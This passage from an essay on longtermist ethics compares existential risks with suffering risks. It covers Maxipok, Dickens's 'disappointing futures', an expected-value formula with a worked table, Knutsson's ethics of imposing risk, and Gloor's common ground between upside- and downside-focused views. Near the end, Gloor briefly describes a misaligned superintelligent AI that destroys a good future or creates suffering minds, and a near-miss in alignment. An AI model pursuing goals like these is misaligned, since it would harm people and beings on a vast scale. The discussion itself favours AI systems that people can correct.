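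These are good reasons to keep the rule for some purposes, but they don't justify using it in the case of the world government, where the figures show that it gives the wrong answer. *Against Maxipok* recommends a broader category of "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The world government, with its loss of 4 per cent of the possible value, would easily qualify. But knowing that a decision is important isn't enough to determine which option to choose, and a change of 0.1 per cent in the value of the entire future would be hard to estimate.

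### Disappointing futures

Some futures lose almost all of humanity's potential without clearly belonging to either category. In *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020) considers a civilisation that avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never comes close to what it could have been. In his main example, about ten billion people live on Earth indefinitely. Poverty has ended and people are somewhat happier than today, but wild animals still suffer and nobody ever settles another planet.

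Dickens thinks it debatable whether this is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom would call it permanent stagnation if the civilisation never reached technological maturity. But if its people could settle space whenever they liked and simply never did, they would be wasting their potential rather than losing it, and there might be no event at which the future's expected value collapsed. Whether it is a suffering catastrophe depends on how much weight animals get. (If people took wild animals with them to the stars, the future could easily be a suffering catastrophe, and Dickens says that it might be worse than extinction.)

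Dickens estimates that a civilisation spread across the galaxy could contain perhaps a trillion times as many happy lives as exist now. Suppose extinction, staying on Earth and settling the galaxy each have a one-in-three chance. Dickens says that eliminating the chance of staying on Earth would be a trillion times better than eliminating the chance of extinction. That holds only if everyone saved from extinction would stay on Earth. If the probability of the eliminated outcome were instead split equally between the other two, the chance of settling the galaxy would rise to one half in either case, and the two measures would be almost equally good.

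Dickens's reasons for expecting a disappointing future do not depend on that comparison. Human life has improved largely because people gain by trading with one another, but animals and people who might never exist have nothing to trade. People also often fail to act on the values they profess. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, but only about 5 per cent of people were vegetarian. Dickens finds these arguments plausible rather than compelling. He judges disappointing futures to be about as probable as existential catastrophes, to within a factor of ten, but harder to prevent, so his best guess is that extra work on existential risk still does more good.

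### When catastrophes differ in value

MacAskill and Assadi measure expected value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, so catastrophe is the zero point of their scale. Their formula is exact as long as an action can't change how bad a catastrophe would be. To allow for such changes, let C<sub>x</sub> and C<sub>b</sub> be the expected values of the future, with the action and without it, if a catastrophe does happen. The expected value with the action is then

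P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> + (1 − P<sub>x</sub>)C<sub>x</sub>.

Subtracting the same expression for the baseline and rearranging gives the overall impact:

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)(K<sub>b</sub> − C<sub>b</sub>) + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>) + (1 − P<sub>x</sub>)(C<sub>x</sub> − C<sub>b</sub>).

The first term now measures K<sub>b</sub> against C<sub>b</sub>, so avoiding a catastrophe is worth more if the catastrophe would have been worse than nothing. The middle term is unchanged. The last term is new and counts the value of making bad futures less bad.

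The earlier example gave the flourishing future a 50 per cent chance, the mixed future and the empty universe 20 per cent each, and the tyranny 10 per cent. At an exchange rate of 1, P<sub>b</sub> is 0.7, K<sub>b</sub> is 85 and C<sub>b</sub> is about −11.7. We can compare three measures. The first moves 5 percentage points from the empty universe to the two OK outcomes, in proportion to their current probabilities. The second moves 5 points from the tyranny in the same way. The third leaves every probability unchanged but halves the tyranny's disvalue, from 40 units to 20, so it no longer exceeds the threshold for a suffering catastrophe.

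| Measure | Change in existential risk (points) | Change in suffering risk (points) | Gain, k = 1 | Gain, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less extinction | −5 | +1.4 | 4.25 | 3.86 |
| Less tyranny | −5 | −3.6 | 6.00 | 7.61 |
| Milder tyranny | 0 | −10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Maxipok ranks preventing extinction and preventing tyranny equally, and gives no credit for making the tyranny milder. Yet at k = 1, preventing tyranny gains about 40 per cent more than preventing extinction, and at k = 2, making the tyranny milder is slightly better than preventing extinction. Under the two-part formula, making the tyranny milder has zero impact at any exchange rate, because it changes neither the chance of a catastrophe nor the value of the OK outcomes.

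Hellish futures are also a problem for Dichotomy itself, because they fit neither of its clusters, one of which is near zero and the other strongly positive. Putting them in the lower cluster wouldn't help, because the differences within that cluster would no longer be small. So anyone who thinks vast suffering is reasonably likely, and that people can do something about it, has a reason to reject Dichotomy, even if all good futures are equally good.

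If "catastrophe" in the formula means only extinction, the tyranny counts among the futures without a catastrophe, and K<sub>b</sub> falls. If misery is probable enough, or the exchange rate is high enough, K<sub>b</sub> is below zero and preventing extinction does harm. This is one way to understand the warning in *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* that such work could have negative expected value.

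### Measures that affect one risk more than the other

Daniel's disaster shelters and his AI that shuts down after 1,000 years change different parts of the formula. The shelters raise P<sub>x</sub> but leave K and the badness of other catastrophes roughly unchanged. The shutdown barely raises P<sub>x</sub> but can greatly improve C<sub>x</sub>. If the AI's victims would otherwise suffer at a constant rate for a billion years, the shutdown would prevent all but a millionth of the suffering.

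Measures of the second kind should not always come first just because the suffering they prevent is worse. Daniel warns his listeners against this argument, since the worst risks may also be very improbable or impossible to reduce. In the table, making the tyranny milder does well partly because the tyranny has a one-in-ten chance and someone has found a way to halve its disvalue. If the tyranny's chance were one in a thousand, the same measure would gain only 0.02 units at k = 1.

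He does think that suffering risks receive less attention than they deserve, since people who work on existential risk have mostly not looked for measures aimed specifically at suffering. Some measures would reduce both kinds of risk. Stronger international cooperation, for instance, could prevent conflicts in which each side makes others suffer to gain an advantage.

### Risking some people's suffering for other people's benefit

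Adding up expected gains and losses ignores who receives them. Knutsson starts from the ethics of risk instead. Someone who stores explosives carelessly acts wrongly even if the explosives never go off. In his view, imposing a risk is especially hard to justify if the possible harm is great, those exposed have not agreed to it, and somebody else gets the benefit. It is even harder to justify if that benefit is a *pure benefit*, meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad.

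He gives the example of driving someone to hospital. If the person is badly injured and needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, it seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual, although this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be unjustifiable to drive this way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

A project to settle space in order to create vast numbers of happy beings might instead lead to suffering more extreme than anything possible today. The victims could not have consented. Unlike a swimmer who risks drowning for enjoyment, they would also have had no chance of benefiting, because a hellish future and a flourishing one would almost certainly contain different individuals.

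Knutsson also rejects the argument that the benefit is to civilisation as a whole rather than to any individual. He compares this to accepting the misery and death of innocent people for the sake of national glory. He concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction or create future value only in ways that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe large-scale suffering.

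The argument sets a moral hurdle that people cannot clear just by pointing out that the benefits to others are larger. It isn't an absolute ban, and it doesn't require the view that nothing has positive value.

One reply to Knutsson uses his own example. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone saves billions of people from death, so it is much more like the drive to hospital than the drive for pleasure. If some of the survivors' distant descendants suffer terribly, that is a side effect of a rescue. A surgeon who saves a young patient also makes it possible for the patient to have miserable descendants. If that possibility were enough to make the rescue wrong, it would count against a lot of ordinary medicine, and against having children. Knutsson partly accepts this implication. He notes that saving a life can expose later people to harm, and that not creating new beings is an exceptionally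 effective way to spare them. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the principle.

However, the reply defends preventing extinction by appealing to the eight billion people alive now, not to the 10<sup>16</sup> or more who might follow them. On that basis, a disease that would kill everyone is only about twice as bad as one that would kill half of us, and the much greater difference Parfit saw between the two wars disappears. The reply also doesn't justify settling space to create more happy people, which is a clear case of a pure benefit. To defend that, one has to claim that a large enough benefit to some people can justify a small enough risk of torment to others, and Knutsson's example of the careless driver is meant to make that claim hard to accept.

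### Where the two priorities agree

People who disagree about these questions can often support the same work. Knutsson recommends preventing the worst global conflicts and improving political institutions, whether the aim is to create value or to avoid suffering. Lukas Gloor, who has looked for such common ground in more detail, distinguishes "upside-focused" views, which in practice prioritize bringing about very good futures, from "downside-focused" views, which prioritize preventing bad ones.

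Gloor puts the boundary very roughly at an exchange rate of 100 between extreme suffering and extreme happiness, but in the table, preventing the milder tyranny overtakes preventing extinction at a rate just below 2. The figures differ mostly because of factual assumptions. Gloor expects extremely good futures to be much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would bring them about on purpose, whereas an extremely bad future requires things to go wrong in very specific ways.

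Gloor finds the most agreement on artificial intelligence. A superintelligent AI with goals unrelated to human values could destroy the prospect of a good future and also create suffering minds whenever they were useful to it, so both sides have reason to want its goals to match ours. The danger is a near miss, in which its goals almost match ours. An AI that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstood happiness, might do worse than one with goals unrelated to minds. Gloor therefore favours systems that people can still correct, more time before irreversible decisions, and designs that do not produce the worst outcomes when they fail.

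There is less agreement about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Gloor thinks it at least 80 per cent likely that civilisation would recover from such a disaster and go on to settle space, perhaps with worse values or politics. Preventing the disaster would avoid that possible decline, but it would also make people somewhat more likely to settle space, which carries risks of suffering. He tentatively concludes that work to prevent these disasters is unpromising for people with downside-focused views, and might be harmful by their standards.

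Even so, he argues that they should not try to make extinction more likely, because many other people care deeply about humanity's survival and cooperating with them does more good than working against them. He thinks those people should in turn put some effort into reducing suffering risks, to make up for the harm that their work may do by downside-focused standards.

Whether people have reason to support a measure against a suffering risk depends on how it reduces the risk. Gloor gives the example of a huge, mostly happy future population in which 1 per cent suffer greatly. Almost everyone has reason to support a measure that helps the 1 per cent without affecting the rest, but only someone with a strongly suffering-focused view would welcome a measure that prevented the suffering by preventing the whole future.
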